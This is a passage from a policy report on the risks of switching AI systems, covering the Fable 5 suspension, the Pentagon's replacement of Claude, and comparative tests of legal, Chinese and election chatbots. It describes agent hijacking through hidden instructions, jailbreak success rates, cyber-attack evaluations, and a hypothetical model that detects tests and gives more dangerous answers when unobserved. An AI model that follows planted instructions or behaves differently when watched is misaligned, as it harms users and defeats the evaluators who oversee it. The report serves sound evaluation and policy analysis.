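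Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. Even if the results are right, they cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. There was a reasonable case for a short pause, because a small flaw in those safeguards could have been the first sign of a larger one and officials had only three days of public use to go on.

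Anthropic pointed out that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that no developer can yet rule out narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases.

This is a case of unequal scrutiny. Many people had searched Fable 5 for weaknesses, so it was likely that somebody would find one. If a regulator acts on each discovery without checking whether rival models have the same weakness, it penalises the model that people have examined most. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

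- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

The first criterion requires a comparison with other models before anyone decides how serious a jailbreak is. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on it.

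### What people used in the meantime

Anthropic's other models stayed available. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so most of its users could go back to whatever they had used the week before, for which they already had habits and checks. That made this switch much safer than moving to an unfamiliar system.

The organisations using Mythos 5 may have lost more, because they relied on it to find flaws before attackers did. The government let Anthropic restore access for some US organisations on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Customers got the model back the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

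Two analysts quoted in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) expected the suspension to drive users to Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off once people have downloaded them. One of them, Paul Triolo, thought companies and governments would also consider models from Europe and Canada.

The evidence that this happened is weak. Four days after the order, Gordon reported that the previous week's four most-used models on OpenRouter, a popular service for accessing different AI models, were all Chinese. But Anthropic received the order late on the Friday of that week, so most of that use came before the suspension. Gordon also wrote that demand for Chinese models on OpenRouter had already overtaken demand for American ones.

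Price is a more likely explanation. A million tokens (short pieces of text) of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about 14 times as much. Someone willing to pay that much for the most capable model on the market had little reason to choose DeepSeek's, which Gordon puts roughly level with American models from February and March.

Gordon also reports that shares in the Chinese developer Knowledge Atlas rose by over 30% on the Monday after the suspension. The company had just released a new model, GLM-5.2, which could explain some of the rise, and a share price reflects only what investors expect.

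No published figures appear to compare use before and after the suspension. OpenRouter's daily records could provide them. If the suspension led users to switch to Chinese models, those models' share should have risen faster after 12 June than in the weeks before, and most among customers who had tried Fable 5. A lasting effect might take longer to appear, because a government that now distrusts American suppliers may need a year or more to change its plans. Judging whether such a move would raise risk requires side-by-side safety tests of Chinese and American models.

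### Automatic fallback

Anthropic added a new classifier when Fable 5 came back. The classifier is a small AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous, and it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. This is automatic fallback, in which software switches models under a rule set in advance.

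In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so fallback may do little to reduce the danger from the requests that prompted the suspension. It is more useful against jailbreaks nobody has found yet, because a blocked request never reaches the model with the most dangerous abilities.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so some users will get Opus 4.8 when they wanted Fable 5. Let *f* be the share of tasks that fall back, *p* the main model's failure rate on the tasks it keeps, and *p*′ the stand-in's failure rate on the tasks it receives. The overall failure rate is

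(1 − *f*)*p* + *fp*′.

Suppose that 5% of a programmer's tasks fall back and that Fable 5 fails on 2% of the rest. These figures are invented.

| Stand-in's failure rate on the tasks it receives | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 2.9% |

The overall rate barely moves even when the stand-in does badly, so a deployer that watches only the average could miss the problem. The tasks that fall back are also unrepresentative, because a classifier that looks for cyberattacks will tend to pick out security work, where a mistake may do more damage than elsewhere. A deployer should therefore test the stand-in on the kind of request it will receive.

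Anthropic's notice to users also helps, because people have trouble telling when the model behind a tool has changed, as Mohanty and colleagues found with facial recognition. Someone who knows that Opus 4.8 wrote a piece of code can check it accordingly.

Deployers can write their own fallback rules, for example to keep a service running when a vendor's model goes down. This gives them more time to test the replacement than other switches do. The clinic could choose a backup chatbot months before it needs one, test it on the same 300 questions as its main chatbot, and repeat the test whenever either vendor releases an update. Without those tests, the clinic would switch during an outage without knowing how well the backup performs.

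### The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

The US Department of Defense replaced Claude because of a dispute over terms of use, not a malfunction. Claude had been the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused the term in February.

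Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 27 February Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he was labelling the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work. Many of the other dates below come from the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

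| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses the new terms |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its products removed within 180 days |
| 1 May | Seven other companies sign agreements covering classified networks |
| 27 August | A judge in San Francisco strikes down one of two designations |
| 2 September | The 180 days run out |
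| 10 September | A senior official puts the move at about 90% complete |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation |
| Early October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the seven companies included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. The hardest system to change was Maven, a platform run by the contractor Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets. Palantir had built many of Maven's workflows with Anthropic's coding tool, and would have to rebuild parts of the software.

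### How the Pentagon tested the alternatives

At the start of March, the Pentagon began asking 25 heavy users of AI across five regional commands to try models from OpenAI, Google and others, to find out which best supported military operations. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story, relies on an unnamed senior official for its account of the test. The official said the models responded differently to the same prompts, that rewording a prompt for each model helped, and that users objected less than the Pentagon had expected. The official would not share measurements or rankings, but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation.

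A trial like this can show which model people like working with, but it is a poor way to find rare, serious mistakes. Suppose each of the 25 users had carefully checked 40 answers and found no dangerous errors in the total of 1,000. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30 dangerous answers a day if the military asked the model 10,000 questions a day. The test also ran on a separate platform from Maven, so it could not show how well a new model would work in Maven's workflows.

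ChatGPT went through security testing as well as the trial with the 25 users. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work on 31 August after months of this testing. Security testing matters for keeping secrets, but it doesn't show whether a system's answers are right.

In a March Reuters story published by Air Force Times (2026), Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement for a system already running on military networks could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished in about seven months. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or officials may have shortened the process, but no public evidence shows which.

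### Complaints and results

The same Reuters story described resistance from staff, former officials and contractors, many of them unnamed. One contractor called Claude the best model available and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said that people had gone back to searching large sets of data by hand in Excel. Developers stood to lose the AI agents they had built, and some staff delayed the change, hoping for a settlement. These complaints came early in the phase-out, before the Pentagon had signed most of its new agreements, so they are better evidence of the disruption caused by switching than of the quality of the replacements.

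Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* described another danger of switching. Operators had learned through months of use which of Claude's answers to double-check, so the heaviest users had the most to relearn. Kahn, who studies people's tendency to delegate too much to machines, warned that operators would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The workers in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues had the same problem.

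By September, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, was saying that Maven had moved to other models months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that replacing Claude had had no operational impact. Michael ran the transition and Sankar's company carried out much of it, so neither is a neutral witness. Their account could still be true, since rival models had improved a good deal since March.

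Vincent also quotes an unnamed official who pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. A different model on the same platform would have had the same limits, so the twelvefold difference isn't a fair measure of the loss from switching models.

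None of these accounts gives the rate of serious mistakes for Claude or its replacements. The military had used Claude in operations against Iran, but the official who spoke to Bloomberg declined to say whether AI had played any role in a strike on a primary school there, citing an investigation. Outsiders therefore can't compare the failure records of the old system and the new ones.

### Two courts and two arguments

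The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights. He also said that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, and that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "kill switch". It argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

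Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached different conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked Trump's government-wide ban (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

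The appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, under a broader 2018 law, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using an old version for ever. It held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, and thought it did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

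The training risk the majority described applies to every company that updates its models, so changing supplier does not remove it. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" has less reason to restrict its model, but it could still change the model or make a mistake in an update. Michael's plan to use several suppliers is a better answer. He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. If one supplier withdraws or falls behind, the military can turn to another, although it then has to test several models instead of one.

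The majority also accepted that Hegseth did not have to seek a narrower remedy. It described his decision as "a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining each use of Claude. An alternatives assessment would have involved that examination, because a model good enough for summarising documents may not be good enough for choosing targets. The ruling covers only what the law allowed, so it does not establish whether the switch was wise.

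Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will probably remain free to buy from another supplier.

### Whether any of these was a regrettable substitution

The table checks each case against both parts of the definition.

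| Case | Was the old system known to be harmful? | Was the replacement as harmful or worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Yes, from PIRG's tests | Not established |
| Fable 5 | It had a known weakness, but Anthropic knew of no harm from it | Similar on the flaws Amazon found, by Anthropic's tests, and otherwise not established |
| The Pentagon | Only if Anthropic's restrictions count as a harm | Not established |

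The evidence does not show that any of the three switches meets the definition of regrettable substitution. The Kumma case looks most like the chemical cases because it involved a public scandal, a quick return to sale and doubt about what the product now contained. But the new model may have been an improvement.

The Fable 5 suspension comes closest to a regrettable substitution if we consider only the flaws in Amazon's report. If the models people went back to could find those flaws just as well, the suspension did nothing about that danger, and on this view its net effect was the harm of switching. But it also removed the chance that someone would find a much worse jailbreak during those 18 days. It lowered total risk if the expected harm from such a jailbreak exceeded the harm from lost work and delayed security fixes. Nobody has published an estimate of either harm.

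Whether the Pentagon's switch was regrettable depends partly on whose harm we count. If the new suppliers allow uses that Anthropic prohibited, the military runs less risk of a model refusing an order, but people under surveillance or near a target may face more risk of harm. In Graham and Wiener's terms, that would be a risk transformation. The Pentagon could help settle the rest by publishing its evaluation, if that includes error rates as well as users' preferences. Kumma would be much cheaper to check, since anyone could buy the bear for $99 and repeat PIRG's conversations with each model it offers.

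## Side-by-side tests of AI systems

A comparative evaluation tests the current AI system and its possible replacements on the same tasks, under the same conditions, for the same harms. Repeating PIRG's conversations with each of Kumma's models would be a small comparative evaluation. Researchers have run much larger ones on legal research tools, American and Chinese models, and chatbots that answer questions about voting. A buyer could have used some of these tests to avoid a worse product, but only if the buyer noticed what the tests left out.

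### Legal research tools

In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and many similar incidents followed. The long-established legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were soon marketing their AI research tools as more reliable. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". By January 2024, at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms were using some form of AI.

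The publishers' tools first search a legal database for documents relevant to the question, then pass them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This should make fabricated answers less common, because the model does not have to rely only on its training. But the answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong documents or the model misreads the documents it receives.

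Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools and OpenAI's GPT-4 on 202 legal questions. They publicly registered the questions beforehand, so they could not later pick the ones that made the vendors look bad. Eighty were general questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 were about rules that vary by place or had changed. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

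The researchers marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and cited a source that supported it, as incomplete if it was a refusal or gave no source, and as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Another marker, who had not seen the original marks, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

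The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers and gives the share of the rest that were hallucinations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

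GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three, so a firm that moved from GPT-4 to Lexis+ AI would have received fewer false answers, though still far more than the advertising suggested. The benefit of moving to either of the other two is less clear, because they answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and Magesh and colleagues found that the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy. Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a complete answer to most questions, but a buyer who looked only at the hallucination rate would have ranked it equal to Lexis+ AI.

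The test also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary and gave it no documents to search. A lawyer using a general chatbot that could search the web might have gotten better results.

The specialist tools' errors were harder to spot than invented cases, which anyone can discover by looking them up. One Westlaw answer described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which is impossible. A Lexis+ AI answer treated an overruled case as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. Magesh and colleagues warn that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read and understand the source to find them.

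Suppose lawyers catch 90% of the cases the old tool invents but only 50% of the cases the new tool misdescribes. They then miss one in ten of the old tool's errors and one in two of the new tool's. The new tool would have to make fewer than a fifth as many errors to leave fewer in the firm's court filings. These catch rates are hypothetical, but they show how a tool with a lower error rate can do more harm.

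Law firms could not have learned the error rates from the vendors, who had published no evidence for their claims. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after they had released their first results. The tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three, so before it was tested, a firm comparing published results would have had no data on the worst product.

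These results are now old. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the researchers finished testing the first in April 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the products now on sale. In a newer study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, which suggests that current models know a good deal of law. But it was a multiple-choice test of models, so it did not measure how often a commercial tool cites a case that does not support its answer.

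### American and Chinese models

Customers who considered Chinese models after the suspension of Fable 5 had less information than law firms, which were choosing between products from familiar publishers. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, had tested some of those models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.

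Part of the evaluation covered agent hijacking. CAISI describes this as an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, to trick it into doing harm. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

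The testers also found that, with a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A company that wanted an agent to read its customers' emails would have had good reason to avoid DeepSeek's models, but it would not have discovered this by comparing prices or accuracy.

The design has several weaknesses:

- **The ratio for hijacking hides the rates.** "Twelve times" could mean 60% against 5%, or 6% against 0.5%. The second is a much smaller problem for a deployer, and NIST's summary does not say which is closer to the truth.
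- **The jailbreak figures come from one technique.** A developer that had trained its model to resist that technique would do well on the test and might still do badly on another.
- **The American figures combine different kinds of model.** One of the four, gpt-oss, is open-weight like DeepSeek's. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers needs to compare DeepSeek with gpt-oss, and an average that includes models it can't download is of limited use.

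The evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The testers measured how often models repeated misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party, but published no equivalent measure for any other government. An independent replication would therefore be useful, but a gap of 94% against 8% is too large to ignore on these grounds, especially since anyone can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the test.

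CAISI has continued to test Chinese models. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's benchmark results to make sure that errors in the test set-up were not lowering the model's scores. CAISI estimated that the best American models tend to be about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

The newest of these comparisons is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The testers gave the model known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to write code that exploits them. Kimi K3 did not gain the most serious kind of control, the ability to run any code, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models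 did so in an average of 20.

The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, reached step 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times.

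Kimi K3's weaker results don't show that it is less dangerous in an attacker's hands, because the test measured what the models can do rather than what a criminal can get them to do. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

This rough calculation assumes that an American model succeeds in seven of ten attacks with its safeguards off, and Kimi K3 in one of ten. Attackers would then succeed more often with the American model only if its safeguards let through more than one attack in seven, or about 14%. This threshold is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate below 1% or above 40%, and because the simulated network had no defenders.

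A deployer who wants to use Kimi K3 in a customer service agent would learn little from this, because the assessment covers how well the model attacks others but not how easily others could hijack it. The 2025 figures for DeepSeek do not fill this data gap, since they describe older models from a different company.

### Errors that different models share

Changing vendor fixes a fault only if the new model doesn't have it too. Bisphenol A and its substitutes had similar effects because they were similar in structure, and AI models also have a good deal in common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took pairs of models and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

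| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models built on the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair on the HELM leaderboard, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A customer who switched from one to the other would have kept many of the same faults without knowing it.

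The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how many of a chatbot's errors a customer would see again after switching to a rival. The rival may correctly answer many of the questions that the first chatbot missed. The Colombian law test gives a better idea of how much switching could help. The best model got 9.5% of the questions wrong, but all 15 models failed on only 1.6%. On about five-sixths of the questions that the best model missed, at least one other model answered correctly.

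A buyer doesn't know which model that will be, however. Every other model in the test was less accurate overall, so switching to any of them would have fixed some errors but introduced more. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, a switch can correct old errors and still have low compatibility.

Using several models at once doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority answer of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A clinic that used a second chatbot to check the first could therefore miss a confident wrong answer if both made the same mistake.

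Shared errors can also distort comparisons between AI systems. Marking answers by hand is slow, so many testers have one AI model mark another's. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a marker overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It understates the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. If the clinic used its old chatbot to mark a better rival, the chatbot would mark some of the rival's correct answers as wrong. Magesh and colleagues avoided this by marking the answers themselves.

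Most of this evidence comes from exams. A chatbot that fails to send someone with chest pain to hospital may do so because of its instructions or because it has lost track of a long conversation, and a rival system may have neither fault. The studies are a good reason to check whether a rival repeats the current system's known failures, but a deployer can't predict the result from them.

### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

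Testing the finished product with questions that real people ask comes closer to what a buyer needs. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises one such test from the weeks before the US midterm elections. Gardner's non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), paid a consultancy to put voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The researchers copied popular searches word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

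In an October sample, 13.9% of seven AI systems' answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. The other four averaged about 7%, assuming the researchers asked every system the same number of questions. One of Claude's answers gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

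On these figures, a voter who switched from ChatGPT to Claude after reading about a ChatGPT error would have been worse off. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported the findings to NPR's national audience the day before the election.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that Anthropic objected to IFPG's method. IFPG had done part of its research through an API, the interface that lets developers connect their own software to a model. An Anthropic spokesperson said some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable.

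The objection is reasonable in principle, because a test that leaves out a product's safeguards does not test that product. IFPG's check is the right response, but it was internal, and outsiders would need to see how many questions it covered and how closely the answers matched.

The right interface to test also depends on who is switching. A voter who opens Claude's website gets whatever safeguards Anthropic has built into it, but a local newspaper that builds an election helper on the API may not. IFPG's results could therefore apply to the newspaper even if Anthropic is right about the website.

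The ranking also depends on what is counted. IFPG judged that 5.9% of the answers about how to vote could mislead someone, for example into missing a deadline, but Gardner's summary does not break that figure down by chatbot. A system with many outdated but harmless details could rank below one with fewer, more serious errors. Refusals matter too, because a chatbot that refuses to answer makes no factual errors but doesn't help anyone vote. When researchers asked the voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

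NPR's own test measured a different harm, and a different product, Gemini, did best. Its reporters posed as voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After the reporters said they were in a hurry, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI suggested candidates to some of them, while Gemini kept declining. ChatGPT's relatively good record on deadlines did not predict how it would handle this request. The test used few prompts and covered only New York races, so it is weak evidence of how often chatbots give real voters such advice.

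### When the tested system differs from the one in use

The companies changed their products while people were still debating the results. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on 14 October, describes how the company had strengthened its election safeguards. The next day, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would use a voting information database run by Democracy Works, a non-partisan non-profit. Anthropic also updated Claude's default instructions on its website, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. The October error rates may therefore have been out of date by election day.

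Timing mattered because the share of conversations about the election was about to rise. About 0.5% of US conversations on Claude's website were about elections or voting in one week shortly before mid-October, compared with more than 5% on election day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If the update worked, most voters who used Claude had a better system than the one IFPG had tested. Anthropic says its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources, but the best evidence would come from someone else asking the updated version the same questions. IFPG's planned final report, with data up to election day, could provide that evidence.

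A test can also mislead because the model detects it. Suppose the clinic's rival chatbot detects that 80% of the test questions are tests, and gives dangerous answers to 1% of those and 10% of the rest. Its failure rate on the test is 2.8%. If the old chatbot fails 4% of the time whether or not it is being tested, the rival looks safer, but patients who switch to it will face a failure rate of 10%.

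Testers can make this less likely by using questions that real people have asked, as IFPG did. They also need to use the system for as long as its users would, as PIRG did with Kumma. Magesh and colleagues started a new conversation for every question, which is a suitable way to test a tool for lawyers with a single query but would be a poor test of a companion chatbot.

### Who publishes failures

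No outside group can test every product, so buyers often have to rely on what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 in the previous edition to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, neither xAI nor Midjourney shares any information about its models' risks or what it does to reduce them.

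Companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release and with what effects, which is where a buyer would look for failures. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also reports that developers who sell to businesses are considerably more open than others. That is encouraging for deployers, but the difference is largest in what developers disclose about how they build their models, which does little to help a clinic judge whether a model misses emergencies.

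The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess both safety and openness, whereas the Transparency Index does not judge whether a model is safe. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table shows the grades for two of the six areas. "Current harms" includes safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and known incidents.

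| Company | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B− |
| OpenAI | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | C− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | D− |
| Mistral | D− | F |

The company with the best grade for sharing information also has the best grade for harms, so the reviewers do not seem to have always marked companies down for openness. But documented incidents lowered the grades of companies that did well on benchmarks. Reviewers cited lawsuits over self-harm and deaths when grading OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which disclose much less, were graded only slightly below those two.

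Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud may deserve those grades. Reviewers thought Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results were stronger than expected and credited it for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave. The two companies' failures may also be less visible to English-speaking journalists and American courts. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice, and that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves.

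A buyer should therefore be careful about using either index to choose a product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely any one model performs in use. The grades combine a company's governance and public commitments with its test results, and a company with good policies can still sell a chatbot that gets painkiller doses wrong.

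Buyers who count only published failures can also discourage vendors from publishing their tests. Suppose one vendor reports 20 dangerous answers in a test of 1,000, another publishes nothing, and comparable products fail about 3% of the time. The first vendor is probably the better choice, but a clinic that counts only published failures will pick the second. If enough customers do the same, the first vendor will lose sales for publishing its test and will have a reason to keep the next one private.

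## What buyers are required to compare, and what a sound comparison would involve

If every buyer had to test the alternatives before switching, a vendor could no longer look safe by publishing nothing. None of the main rules on buying and using AI requires this. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the US budget office's memo M-25-22 to federal agencies, comes closest.

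| Rule | Who it covers | Must they stop a failed system? | Must they examine the replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 and its companion, M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Yes, for some important uses | Yes, as far as practicable |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Anyone who chooses to follow it | No, but NIST advises it | No, but some of the advice would help |
| EU AI Act, Articles 20 and 26 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes | No |
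| UK government's AI playbook | Government departments, as guidance | No, but they should plan for it | No, but they should choose a suitable tool |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No | No |

### What each rule requires

M-25-22 covers contracts that agencies have put out to tender or renewed since 30 September 2025. Agencies must test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, and should look for previously unidentified risks. When they evaluate systems independently, they must use their own data, which should resemble real use and stay hidden from the vendor. The memo also encourages agencies to require vendors to roll back updates that fail to meet performance standards.

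A federal agency that replaces a failed chatbot therefore has to examine the new one. It doesn't have to assess the old one on the same points, although the memo calls for periodic reviews that consider "comparative system effectiveness". The memo doesn't cover state and local governments or national security systems, so it would not have governed the replacement of Claude in Maven.

The duty to stop comes from the companion memo, M-25-21. According to The National Law Review, agencies must stop or pause using any high-impact AI that does not meet the memo's minimum requirements. AI is "high-impact" if its output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people, such as whether they can get housing, credit or a government service.

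NIST's framework also applies to companies, but it is voluntary. Two of its recommendations concern switching, and NIST's *Manage* suggests ways to carry them out. Under MANAGE 2.1, organisations should consider "viable non-AI alternative systems", including partly automated ones, when they plan how to manage risk. Under MANAGE 2.4, they should make someone responsible for bypassing or turning off a system that performs badly, and set thresholds for doing so. They should also plan for a backup and work out whom a shutdown would affect.

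A deployer that followed both recommendations would be better prepared than FoloToy or NEDA were. But the only test NIST suggests for the system used next is a set of criteria for bringing back an updated component, which suits a repaired version of the same system better than a competitor's product. NIST describes its suggestions as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety", and it is now revising the framework.

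The EU AI Act is binding, but its main duties on failed systems are not yet in force. Article 20 requires a developer whose high-risk system breaks the Act's rules to fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 26 requires a deployer with reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights to suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities. Neither article requires anyone to compare replacements. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they first use it, but they don't have to compare it with other systems.

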